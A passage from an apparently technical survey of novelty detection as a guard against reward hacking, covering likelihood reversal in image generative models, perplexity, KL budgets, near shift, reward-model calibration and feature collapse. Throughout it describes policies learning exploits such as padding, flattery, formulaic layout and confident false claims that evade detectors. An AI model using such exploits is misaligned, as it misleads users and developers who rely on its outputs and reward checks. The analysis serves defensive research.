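where $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_p$ are the covariances of the unfamiliar and familiar data and $x_0$ is the shared mean. Near a peak the second derivative is negative, so data with less variance score higher. For the two Gaussians the formula is exact and gives 1,152 again. For the images, the variances summed over pixels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 in SVHN's three colour channels and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 in CIFAR-10's. With a simplified Glow whose volume factor is the same for every image, the formula then predicts a higher likelihood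 for SVHN whatever the network's weights. The researchers also checked the prediction by greying images, which shrinks their variance, and the likelihood rose as expected.

The formula is crude, as the paper acknowledges, and holds only near the mean. The proof covers only the simplified Glow, but PixelCNN and the autoencoder also rate unfamiliar data as more likely.

A broader explanation is that these models mostly measure how simple an image is, with variance being one aspect of simplicity. A flat wall behind a house number is easy to predict from neighbouring pixels, while fur or foliage is hard. The high scores of single-colour images fit this explanation. Kirichenko and colleagues (2020) attribute the reversal partly to the architecture of flows, the family of invertible networks that includes Glow. A flow repeatedly predicts half of an image's values from the other half, and it can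 do this well by learning how neighbouring pixels relate in almost any picture, without learning what CIFAR-10 pictures show. The architecture can't be the whole cause, because other kinds of model also show the reversal.

Zhang and colleagues (2021) doubt that typical sets explain much of why models rate unfamiliar data as more likely, and attribute the higher ratings to estimation error. In the Gaussian example, the high density at radius 28 is correct. It is much less obvious that the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs gives high density to house numbers, which the dataset doesn't contain.

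A generative model needs only a tiny error to give unfamiliar images a high likelihood. A Glow trained on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, needed 2.057 bits per dimension for held-out SVHN images. A Glow trained on CIFAR-10 needed 2.389 for the same images, or about 1,020 bits more per image. A model that gave a share $2^{-1020}$ of its probability, around one part in $10^{307}$, to the SVHN Glow's distribution and the rest to CIFAR-10 would therefore score the house numbers as highly as the CIFAR-10 Glow did. No training set is large enough to reveal an error that small, and no one would ever see the model generate a house number.

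Some evidence supports the idea that the model is at fault. Choi and colleagues trained five Glows from different starting points and found that their likelihoods varied more on SVHN than on CIFAR-10. If the high likelihood were a fact about the data, the five models should have given similar values. Subtracting the variance across the models from their average log-likelihood raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.075 to 1.00. But Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce this result with five models in their 2019 paper, so the evidence is weaker than the perfect score suggests. Choi and colleagues also found that Glow maps CIFAR-10 images to radii between 42 and 54, closer to the origin than the shell at 55.4 where samples from its Gaussian concentrate. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that some energy-based models, which learn an unnormalised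 density, do give outliers such as SVHN a lower likelihood, though its own experiments suggest that these models' densities can also be inaccurate on outliers.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, describe a problem that would remain even if a model learned the data's density exactly. A density is probability per unit of volume, so it depends on the coordinates used to record the data. Suppose a pixel's brightness is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, so every value has density 1. If the file stores the square of the brightness instead, the density becomes 5 at brightness 0.1 and 0.56 at brightness 0.9. The pictures haven't changed, but an exact model would now rate dark ones as more likely. Typical sets also depend on the coordinates.

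This objection does not apply to language models, because text consists of discrete tokens and a string has an ordinary probability that stays the same however we number the tokens. The identity above also holds for text, so a model can still assign high probability to low-entropy text of a kind it would almost never generate.

### Corrections and where they fail

The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) checks for likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. It averages the surprisal of a batch of inputs and measures how far this is from the average surprisal of the training set. To set the threshold, the researchers draw many batches of the same size from held-out familiar data and choose a distance that about 99% of them stay within. The table gives the share of unfamiliar batches that the test flagged.

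| Model and training data | Unfamiliar data | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, clothing | Handwritten digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN, clothing | Letters | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The test can detect unfamiliar data that the model rates as more likely, if it can pool enough images. A plain t-test on the likelihoods did about as well, so most of the gain comes from flagging likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low. The test is less reliable on small batches, which is a problem for a guard that has to accept or reject each response separately, because its batch size is one.

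Pooling doesn't help when the familiar and unfamiliar surprisals have the same average, as with the letters in the last row. With a Glow trained on celebrity faces, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 pictures came even closer to the expected surprisal than held-out faces did, so no threshold could reject them and keep the faces. A CIFAR-10 Glow flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 pictures in each. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* adds that finite samples and imperfect models may make typicality too hard to apply properly.

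Some detectors replace surprisal with the length of the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the input. In the Gaussian example, this length equals the radius, so it separates a radius of 28 from one of 55. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) reports that this score does well on various benchmarks despite criticism of the typical-set idea. The score has no direct counterpart for text because tokens cannot vary by small amounts.

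A *likelihood ratio* compares the model with a second, background model:

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log p(x) - \log p_{\text{background}}(x)$$

The background model is meant to capture what all images share, such as smooth surfaces, so that subtracting it leaves what is specific to the training data. One way to build it is to train on randomly perturbed copies of the data. The ratio doesn't depend on coordinates, because the volume factors cancel. A *complexity correction* works in almost the same way. Serrà and colleagues (2019) take the image's surprisal in bits and subtract its size under an ordinary compressor, which amounts to using the compressor as the background model.

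Both corrections depend on the choice of background. In the Gaussian example, a background with variance 0.25 separates familiar data from test data perfectly, with average ratios of about 2,479 for the familiar data and −977 for the test data. A background with variance 4 makes the test data look more familiar than the familiar data, with ratios of 1,841 for the test data and 977 for the familiar data. A developer who doesn't know what the unfamiliar data will look like has to guess which background to use. The choice of compressor in a complexity correction is also a guess, and that correction helps little when the unfamiliar images are as complex as the familiar ones.

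Outlier exposure goes further by training on examples of unfamiliar data. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned PixelCNN++ to give a large collection of miscellaneous web images a lower likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. AUROC rose from 0.158 to 0.758 on SVHN, which was not in that collection. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 0.524 to 0.685, so the model still had difficulty separating images similar to CIFAR-10's. They also found that the variety of the outliers mattered, and that adding noise to familiar images did not produce useful outliers.

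### Perplexity as a warning sign in text

For text, likelihood is usually reported as *perplexity*, the exponential of the average surprisal per token. Low perplexity means that the model predicts the text well. Hendrycks and colleagues tested small language models trained on Penn Treebank, a collection of mostly newspaper text, and got an average AUROC of about 0.8 for telling it apart from other text. But to catch 90% of the unfamiliar sequences, the character-level model's threshold had to flag 99% of the familiar ones. The unfamiliar sequences it missed therefore had lower perplexity than nearly all of the familiar text.

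Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, studied a model trained to summarise BBC news articles. They gave it articles from other publishers, stories from Reddit and casual dialogues, and measured the perplexity of the summaries it wrote. Perplexity separated the dialogues from BBC articles fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.85. For articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the AUROC was 0.424, worse than guessing, because the model's summaries of these articles tended to have lower perplexity than its summaries of BBC articles. A common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted", which is boilerplate that is easy to predict but useless to the reader.

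They also tested whether summaries with lower perplexity were better. Human raters scored summaries from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared the two rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The $\tau$ between low perplexity and human ratings was 0.256 on BBC articles and 0.068 on one set of dialogues. Ignoring ties, the summary with lower perplexity was rated higher about 63% of the time on the familiar articles, but only about 53% of the time, close to chance, on the unfamiliar dialogues, where a guard would be needed.

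Distances between internal representations detected the shift much better. Ren and colleagues used a *relative* Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance of a summary's representation from those of the BBC summaries minus its distance from those of summaries written for general web text. This is a likelihood ratio with a background model, computed on features instead of words, and its AUROC was 0.958 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. The distance was nearly useless for predicting quality within BBC articles ($\tau$ of 0.053), but it did better than perplexity when all the sources were pooled (0.385 against 0.300). Adding the percentile ranks of the distance and perplexity gave 0.415, so the two signals are partly complementary.

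The same method failed to detect one shift in translation. On legal texts, every score computed on the translations had an AUROC between 0.355 and 0.507. This did little harm, because the legal texts shared many words with the training data and the model translated them well.

These were encoder-decoder models from 2022, much weaker than current systems. Ren and colleagues expected the method to transfer to GPT-type models but did not show that it would. Their setting also differs from reward training because the summariser scored its own output, whereas the starting model in a reward guard would score text written by a policy that has since changed.

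### Bland exploits and the KL budget

Coin tosses illustrate this problem for a policy. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time and we toss it 1,000 times, the most likely sequence is all heads. That sequence has a probability of about $10^{-46}$, so in practice nobody will see it. Its surprisal is 105 nats, compared with 325 for a typical sequence with about 900 heads. A guard that flags high surprisal would therefore pass a source that always produced heads.

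Bland, formulaic text is the equivalent of all heads because it uses the most expected word at every step. Repetition is worse, as Holtzman and colleagues (2020) found that GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, gave a repeated phrase a higher probability with each repetition. If a 20-token sentence has a surprisal of 2 nats per token and nine copies follow at 0.1 nats per token, the perplexity falls from 7.4 for the first sentence to about 1.3 for the whole response. If the reward model favours length, each copy raises the proxy reward and makes the response look more familiar to the starting model.

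Reward optimisation favours exploits of this sort. Wang and colleagues describe surface features such as wordiness, politeness and formatting as the most common targets of reward hacking, and argue that policies adopt them because they are easier to produce than better reasoning. They also claim that optimisation pushes a policy into low-density regions of the reward model's training data, but a response that is rare in that data can still be highly probable under the starting model.

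A two-sided test on surprisal would catch the repeated sentence, but it would miss both the confident answer of 28 days from the previous section and a wordy response with typical surprisal.

The likelihood reversal doesn't carry over to a KL penalty, because KL divergence takes the new policy's entropy into account. For the source that only produces heads, the KL divergence from the coin is 105 nats, even though each sequence looks more likely than usual. If a policy collapses onto a single stock response, its KL penalty equals that response's full surprisal, which can easily be tens of nats.

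A KL budget has a different weakness. If the starting model shows a habit in a fraction $p$ of its responses, a policy can show it every time with a KL divergence of only $\log(1/p)$ nats, by sampling from the starting model and keeping only the responses that have the habit. Always using a flattering opening that appears in one response out of 50 takes 3.9 nats, less than best-of-N uses with N = 1,000. If the starting model gives the 28-day answer one time in five, always giving it takes 1.6 nats. A budget of 10 nats allows any habit that the starting model shows at least once in about 22,000 responses.

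The KL budget limits strange strings well, but only on average. Twenty tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 have a probability of about $e^{-230}$, so a policy that always wrote one particular string like this would use about 230 nats. A policy that wrote it in 4% of responses and otherwise behaved as before would use only about 9. A developer who cares about such strings has to check individual responses as well as the mean.

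For single responses, the natural score is the log ratio that KL divergence averages. It is the best possible test of whether the current policy or the starting model wrote a response. But it tells a developer little about whether the reward is right. A policy that exactly maximises the reward minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\tau} - \log Z(x)$$

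where $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Among responses to the same prompt, the ratio then ranks them exactly as the reward model does. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the closer it gets, the more a guard that flags high ratios is just flagging high rewards.

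## Outputs that differ only slightly from the training data

A policy under training starts from a model that already writes fluent text and changes a little at a time, so most of its new responses resemble the ones people have checked. A reward guard will seldom receive text that differs from its reference data as much as house numbers differ from photographs of animals. Researchers call such a gross difference *far shift* and a slight one *near shift*, and detectors handle far shift much better than near shift.

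### What makes a shift near

No agreed number separates near from far, but a simple model shows why the size of the difference matters so much. Suppose a detector reads one number from each item. The number has a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 for familiar and unfamiliar items alike, and the two means are $\delta$ apart. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

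where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal probability. A gap of 3 gives an AUROC of 0.98, a gap of 1 gives 0.76, and a gap of 0.1 gives 0.53, which is close to guessing.

Real detectors use thousands of numbers, without information about which ones will differ for unfamiliar items. Take a representation of 4,096 independent numbers, each with standard deviation 1, and suppose unfamiliar items are shifted by 3 in one direction. A detector that measured only that direction would still reach an AUROC of 0.98. The squared Mahalanobis distance sums the squared deviations in every direction, so the shift adds an average of 9 to a total of about 4,096 that varies by about 90 from one item to the next, and the AUROC drops to 0.53. A shift of 30 would add about 900, making detection almost perfect.

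Li and colleagues found a comparable loss in real image classifiers. When they restricted the Mahalanobis distance to a few directions, chosen using the unfamiliar images, AUROC rose by more than ten points on average. The directions that worked best for one unfamiliar dataset worsened detection of others.

The size of the gap also depends on the representation and the reference data. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) sorts image datasets into near, mid and far by their distance from the familiar data in the feature space of CLIP, a network OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, is mid when the familiar data is CIFAR and far when it is TinyImageNet, another set of small photographs. Three versions of CLIP largely agreed on the order of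 the datasets when the distance used only pictures, but a distance that used class names was unstable across versions.

How close two texts are depends on what the developer wants to know. A French translation of a checked English answer shares almost no words with it but has the same meaning, so it is just as correct. Changing one word of the English answer can make it false.

### From far to near on image benchmarks

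The benchmark *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) shows how steeply detection performance can fall. It draws on ImageNet's standard test set of 50,000 photographs, each labeled as one of 1,000 kinds of object. Some labels are wrong, and some of the mislabeled photographs show an object that isn't any of the 1,000 kinds. The researchers had annotators identify such objects and kept 655 photographs. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, that was originally labeled an electric ray.

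They tested eight classifiers with 21 detectors on these photographs and on 14 older sets. The table gives the share of unfamiliar photographs that are accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the familiar ones. ResNet50 is an old classifier trained on ImageNet alone. EVA02-L, which had extensive pretraining, was the most accurate of the eight.

| Unfamiliar photographs | ResNet50 | EVA02-L |
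|---|---|---|
| Plants (from iNaturalist) | 31.4% | 1.2% |
| Varied photographs (OpenImage-O) | 44.9% | 5.8% |
| Hand-checked unseen classes (NINCO) | 59.4% | 16.9% |
| Classes similar to ImageNet's (SSB-hard) | 73.1% | 33.1% |
| Mislabelled test photographs (Fi-ImageNet-1k) | 80.2% | 65.0% |

Each figure is the best result from 21 detectors on that set. Nobody could know in advance which detector would do best, so all the figures overstate the performance to expect in practice. With the better classifier, detection was nearly perfect on the plant images but only modestly better on the photographs closest to the training data. DINOv3, which has 6.7 billion parameters to EVA02-L's 305 million, reached 64.4% on those photographs.

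Some of the difficulty of older near-shift sets came from images that contained ImageNet objects by mistake. EVA02-L failed to flag 40.2% of a dataset of animal and plant species, but only 15.1% of a small sample from which annotators had removed every such image. Mistakes of this kind probably don't explain the 65.0%, because annotators compared each of the 655 photographs with the ImageNet classes it most resembled. But the photographs had all got past human checkers when ImageNet was built, so they are harder than a random sample of near-shift images. Reward exploits are selected in a similar way.

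The same result is less extreme on OpenOOD, a standard test suite. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) lists SSB-hard and NINCO as OpenOOD's near sets for ImageNet, and iNaturalist, OpenImage-O and Textures (surface patterns) as its far sets. The CLIP-based detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.967 on Textures, 0.842 on NINCO and 0.802 on SSB-hard. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, it separated handwritten digits almost perfectly (0.9997) but reached only 0.842 on CIFAR-10.

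### What pretraining changed

In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) used image networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger labelled collection, to raise the AUROC on a near-shift test, telling CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, from 0.85 to 0.96. But ImageNet-21k has its own categories for cats, lorries and most of the other things that the test treats as unfamiliar, so the network had already learned to tell them apart.

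Newer networks do nearly as well without labels or further training. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) fits a single Mahalanobis distance to the representations of DINOv3, which learned from unlabelled images. With 200 ImageNet classes as the in-distribution data, AUROC on SSB-hard rose from 0.714 with the small version of the network to 0.865 with the large version, and AUROC on NINCO rose from 0.700 to 0.908. A more elaborate detector gave almost the same results on the large version, so at that size the network mattered more than the detector.

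Near shift remains hard to detect despite these gains. Li and colleagues gave a linear classifier an unfair advantage by training it on both familiar and unfamiliar images, using features from DINOv2 ViT-G/14, one of the largest networks of the previous generation. It still fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD. Near shift is also hard for methods based on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. The best average AUROC on near pairs of small-image datasets in *DUO* (2026) was 0.835. *ICONIC-444* (2026) found that CLIP-based detectors generally did worse than specialised ones on photographs from an industrial setting, and attributed this to thin coverage in pretraining.

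A large network's features often contain the difference that a detector misses. Rozumnyi and colleagues show this with networks that represent pictures and words in one space. Their detector compares a picture with the names of the 1,000 familiar classes and with a list of unfamiliar names, and flags the picture if too much of the similarity falls on the unfamiliar names. Using SigLIP2-g, one of the best of these networks, the detector missed 68.9% of the 655 photographs when the unfamiliar names came from a general dictionary, 51.3% when they were close relatives of each familiar class written by a language model, and 6.0% when they were the true names of the objects in the photographs.

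Similarly, Fort and colleagues raised AUROC from 0.96 to 0.987 by showing their network one example of each unfamiliar class. But this kind of improvement transfers poorly to other unfamiliar data. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) fitted detectors to examples of unfamiliar data, then tested them on images from the same dataset and from a dataset the detectors had never seen. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, a linear detector on the network's features scored 94.5 on the first test and 74.7 on the second (AUROC times 100). A distance-based score with no fitting to unfamiliar data reached 80.8, so fitting to the examples had made detection worse. Good results on held-out copies of known exploits would therefore be weak evidence that a reward guard can detect new ones.

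### An early test on a reward model

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) applied these ideas to a reward model that scored summaries. The model was a version of DeBERTa, a language model that is small by current standards. The test data were pairs of summaries in which people had marked the better one. To create a distribution shift, the researchers machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish or German, and averaged the results over the three languages.

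They measured accuracy and calibration error. Accuracy is the share of pairs that the reward model ranked the same way people did. To calculate calibration error, they grouped pairs by the model's Bradley-Terry confidence in its choice, then averaged the gap between that confidence and the share of pairs it ranked correctly.

| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC of detector |
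|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | – |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 0.63 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 0.73 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 0.77 |

Translating the responses lowered the reward model's accuracy by nearly seven points but barely changed its confidence. Assuming the calibration error was all overconfidence, average confidence was about 87% on the English pairs and 86% on the pairs with translated responses. Translating only the prompts had little effect on accuracy. In a separate test, even random prompts lowered accuracy less than the researchers expected, which suggests that the model judged summaries mostly without using the text they summarised.

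In a separate test, the researchers controlled the size of the shift by randomly inserting, deleting or replacing words in the responses, with some probability for each word. They repeated the experiment ten times. As they changed more words, accuracy fell immediately but confidence fell more slowly, so the model was most overconfident under near shift. When they changed many words, confidence collapsed too, and the model ended up better calibrated than on clean English. Translation had a similar effect to changing about 15% of the words. The researchers conjecture that the reward model's multilingual pretraining made foreign text fairly familiar to it.

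Their detector borrows the energy score from image classification. For a pair of responses with rewards $r_0$ and $r_1$, it is

$$S = -\log\left(e^{r_0}+e^{r_1}\right)$$

and a high value marks the pair as unfamiliar. They chose it partly because it needs only the reward model's outputs. It worked better on heavily damaged text than on lightly damaged text, and poorly on translations. At a true positive rate of 95%, the false positive rate was 71% for translated responses.

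The energy score has a worse problem as a guard against exploits, because it is close to the negative of the larger reward in a pair. An ordinary pair with rewards of 2 and 1 has an energy of −2.3. If an exploit gets a reward of 6 and the other response gets 1, the energy is −6.0. The detector treats lower energy as more familiar, so it rates the pair with the exploit as more familiar than the ordinary pair. Adding 3 to both rewards also lowers the energy by 3, although it changes no preference.

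Even a perfect detector of translations would have predicted the reward model's errors poorly, because the model ranked 27.7% of the English pairs wrongly, compared with 34.3% of the pairs with translated responses.

Neither kind of shift resembles an exploit. Translation changes nearly every word but is meant to preserve quality, though a clumsy translation may spoil the better summary and make the human label wrong. Random word changes lower the quality and usually the reward, while an exploit raises the reward. LeVine and colleagues say that their word changes do not represent any real-world shift, and that the human labels may no longer hold when many words are changed. If both summaries are unintelligible, a reward model that is right half the time and 50% confident is behaving properly.

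Language models have since made unfamiliar text easier to detect. Barkley and colleagues tested detectors on CLINC150, a set of short requests to a digital assistant in which the unfamiliar requests fit none of the known purposes. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.791 with the 2018 model BERT and 0.903 with Qwen3-4B. But the unfamiliar requests differ from the known ones in topic, which language models can be expected to represent clearly.

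### Exploits made of ordinary text

The exploits that Wang and colleagues call most common, such as wordiness, politeness and formatting, are near shifts because each already occurs in answers people have checked.

*Padding* is the easiest small difference to measure. Suppose the lengths of checked answers are normally distributed with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 80, and the policy learns to add 80 words of filler. A guard that flags anything longer than 95% of checked answers would catch about 26% of the padded ones. It would also flag answers that are long because the question is hard.

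Flattery may take a single sentence. Some detectors, including those of Barkley and colleagues, average the network's internal vectors over all the words, so a 12-word compliment to the user in a 200-word answer has a weight of about 6% in the detector's input.

A formulaic layout can make a response look more familiar than an honest one. If most checked answers had headings, bullet points and a closing summary, a response with all of these is close to the centre of the reference data. Distance-based detectors flag only responses far from the centre, so a policy can lower its novelty score by using this layout for every answer, even those that need only one line.

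*Confident false claims* differ least from the training data. A policy can drop "I think" or "as of my last update" and keep the rest of the sentence, or replace a correct detail with a wrong one of the same kind.

### One word apart

A correct response to the question "In which month is Earth closest to the Sun?" is "Earth is closest to the Sun in January. The distance is then about 147 million kilometres, some 5 million less than at the farthest point of the orbit." Changing "January" to "July" makes the response wrong, but many people would believe it because July is hot in the northern hemisphere.

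To see what detectors would measure, suppose the starting model gives "January" a probability of 70% and "July" 25%, and the rest of the text is equally predictable after either. Suppose also that the reward model has not learned the fact and scores the "January" response 4.0, the "July" response 4.1, and an evasive response 1.0.

| Score | "January" | "July" |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 28 words | 28 words |
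| Surprisal of the month | 0.4 nats | 1.4 nats |
| Chance of beating the rival | 95.3% | 95.7% |
| Energy, paired with the rival | −4.05 | −4.14 |

Response length does not distinguish the two answers. The wrong answer has higher surprisal, but only by one nat. If the surprisal of whole responses has a standard deviation of 8 nats, this difference gives an AUROC of about 0.54. If the starting model shared the popular mistake, "July" would have lower surprisal than "January". Confidence and energy both make the wrong answer look slightly more in-distribution, because they follow the reward.

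Feature distances depend on what the network represents. The two responses will not have exactly the same internal vector, but a network that never needed to represent the fact may give them almost the same one. Both months also appear in many checked answers, so neither response is necessarily far from the reference data. Several reward models would disagree about "July" only if some of them had learned the fact and others had not.

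A good current reward model has probably learned that the answer is January, so it would rank the two responses correctly and there would be no exploit for a detector to find. The hard cases are questions whose answers the reward model has not learned, because a detector built from the same network is likely to lack them too. Which response is correct depends on a fact about Earth's orbit, so a reliable check has to get that fact from a reference work, a person or a better-informed judge.

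### When an exploit has to become common

A defender of novelty detection can reply that one such answer hardly matters. An exploit raises the average proxy reward by its frequency times the extra score it earns, so a trick that gains one point in one response out of 1,000 adds only 0.001. As training continues, it pushes the policy to use the trick more often, and a detector that examines many responses together may then find the trick even if it would miss it in a single response.

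Comparing many responses at once is a good way to detect changes in habits of style. Suppose 20% of the starting policy's answers open with a compliment and training raises the share to 25%. No single compliment is suspicious, but in a sample of about 580 responses, the new rate would be three standard errors above the old one. If the share rose to 60%, a few dozen responses would be enough.

False claims are harder to count because they may have no words in common, as when one answer gives the wrong month and another the wrong dose. Suppose 5% more responses contain an error, and each error adds one nat of surprisal. The average surprisal then rises by 0.05 nats. With the same spread of 8 nats, detecting that rise at three standard errors takes about 230,000 responses. A small, harmless change in style could easily move the average by more than 0.05 nats.

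An exploit can also be rare overall because the policy may use it only on prompts where it raises the reward. For example, if flawed answers about drug doses earn high scores, the policy may learn to give them whenever it is asked about doses. If those questions make up one in 1,000 prompts, the exploit appears in 0.1% of all responses. Sorting responses by topic would reveal it, but only if the developer thought to sort by that topic and had a score that changes when a dose is wrong.

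## Feature collapse: when new inputs look the same inside the model

A detector can detect a wrong dose only if the numbers it uses differ between the right dose and the wrong one. Most detectors use a network's features, the list of numbers the network computes just before its output. Training shapes those features for another purpose and may remove that difference. In the extreme case, called *feature collapse*, the network gives an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one.

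### What a label leaves out

Suppose a classifier sorts pictures into airplanes, cats and trucks, and its training loss depends only on the three class scores. The network could reduce each picture to three numbers, one each for wings, fur and wheels. Every airplane would become (1, 0, 0), every cat (0, 1, 0) and every truck (0, 0, 1), and the classifier would make no mistakes on these classes. A dog has fur, so it would also become (0, 1, 0). The shape of its muzzle distinguishes it from a cat, but no training label depended on muzzles, so training did not require the network to represent them.

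No later calculation can recover the muzzle from the features. A feature-based detector applies some rule $s$ to the features $f(x)$, so if $f(x_1)=f(x_2)$, then $s(f(x_1))=s(f(x_2))$. This holds for any $s$, including a Mahalanobis distance, a density model or another neural network.

If the features of familiar and new inputs overlap only partly, the same reasoning gives a ceiling. Any rule flags some share of the new items and some share of the familiar ones. Let $t$ be the largest gap between those two shares that any rule on the features can achieve. Then

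$$\text{AUROC} \le \tfrac{1}{2} + t - \tfrac{t^2}{2}$$

With $t = 0.1$, no detector that reads these features can exceed 0.595, even if a person could easily tell the original inputs apart.

Li and colleagues trained this airplane, cat and truck classifier on small photographs, and it was right about 95% of the time. When they used the Mahalanobis distance of its features to detect pictures of dogs, the AUROC was 0.537. In a plot of the features' two main directions of variation, the dogs lie almost entirely on top of the cats.

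That result does not prove that the network discarded the difference. The plot shows only two of hundreds of directions, and a better detection rule than Mahalanobis distance might have found the dogs.

### What the features still contain

Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on both familiar and unfamiliar images. Its performance gives an idea of how well a better rule could do. They also applied it to four smaller networks trained on ImageNet, where it could not cleanly separate familiar from unfamiliar images on the harder datasets. They treat the gap between the oracle's AUROC and a perfect score as irreducible error.

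The oracle bounds only the performance of linear rules. In the earlier Gaussian example, the unfamiliar points had the same centre as the familiar ones but half the spread. A linear classifier would do no better than chance there, while distance from the centre separates the groups perfectly. The oracle's shortfall is a good estimate of what the features lack, but it may be too high, because a curved boundary could do better.

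The second source of error is the dilution described in the previous section, which lowered the AUROC of Li and colleagues' Mahalanobis detectors by more than ten points on average. To measure that loss, they found the main directions of variation in the familiar and unfamiliar features together, tried keeping the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, and reported the best result. For the two vision transformers among the four networks, this closed nearly all of the gap between the ordinary Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

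A real detector can't do this because the procedure needs the unfamiliar images, both to find the directions and to choose how many to keep. Two published methods try to find useful directions from familiar data alone: the relative Mahalanobis distance, which Ren and colleagues used on summaries, and ViM, which combines features with class scores. On ImageNet-OOD, neither gave the transformers more than a negligible gain, and some results got worse.

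Another of their experiments shows that describing the familiar features accurately is not enough for good detection. They fitted a Gaussian to each class in the features of an ImageNet classifier, then gradually replaced the fitted covariances with one that treats all directions alike. Detection steadily improved as the fit to the familiar data got worse. A likely reason is that Mahalanobis distance divides by the spread in each direction, so it gives the most weight to directions in which familiar data hardly vary, and unfamiliar data need not differ in those directions.

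### Making a network keep more

If training discards differences between inputs, one response is to prevent that. The main proposals, which date from 2020 to 2022 and come from research on small image classifiers, fall into two families.

The first family ties distances between features to distances between inputs. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, state the requirement as

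$$K_L\, d(x_1,x_2) \;\le\; d\big(f(x_1),f(x_2)\big) \;\le\; K_U\, d(x_1,x_2)$$

The lower bound prevents collapse by requiring different inputs to have different features. The upper bound keeps the features from changing sharply when the input changes slightly. A developer can enforce both with a penalty on the network's gradients, which slows training, or with *spectral normalisation*, which divides each layer's weights by the largest factor by which they can stretch a vector.

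Spectral normalisation prevents collapse only in networks with residual connections, where each layer adds a correction $g(x)$ to its input $x$. If the correction changes by at most $c$ times as much as the input, with $c$ below 1, then

$$(1-c)\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert \;\le\; \lVert (x_1+g(x_1))-(x_2+g(x_2))\rVert \;\le\; (1+c)\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert$$

The correction is too small to cancel the difference between the inputs, but this guarantee weakens with depth. With $c=0.5$ and ten layers, the network may shrink a difference to a thousandth of its size or enlarge it 58 times.

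The second family makes the network keep more information about the input. *Reconstruction* adds a second network that is trained to rebuild the input from the features. *Contrastive* training trains the network to produce different features for different images. An *invertible* network cannot lose any information before its final layer.

Mukhoti and colleagues trained classifiers on handwritten digits and fitted one Gaussian per class to the features. In two older designs without residual connections, the features of clothing images overlapped with those of digits. In a residual network with spectral normalisation, the two groups separated. Because both the design and the normalisation changed, the comparison does not isolate the effect of either.

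The gains were smaller on colour photographs. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, their method reached an AUROC of 0.979 on house numbers, compared with 0.944 for a plain classifier's uncertainty. On CIFAR-100, a near shift, it reached 0.913 compared with 0.894, and an ensemble of five ordinary classifiers did slightly better, at 0.921.

These figures measure novelty detection. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) tested whether the same methods could tell a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones as images became more distorted. The table gives the AUROC for that task. In the driving column, the network labels each pixel of images from a simulator in which daylight fades and rain gets heavier.

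| Source of the uncertainty score | CIFAR-10, distorted | CIFAR-100, distorted | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier's probabilities | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.854 |
| Ensemble of classifiers | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.863 |
| Spectral normalisation, score from the output layer (SNGP) | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.853 |
| Spectral normalisation, score from feature density (Mukhoti and colleagues) | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.467 |
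| Reconstruction, score from feature density | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.744 |

Mukhoti and colleagues' method detects novelty well but did worst at finding errors, and in the driving test it was worse than guessing. Postels and colleagues explain that features hold a lot of information irrelevant to whether an answer is right, so an input can have unusual features for harmless reasons. SNGP matched or beat the plain classifier, and it is the only one of the table's three remedies that takes its score from the classifier's predictions.

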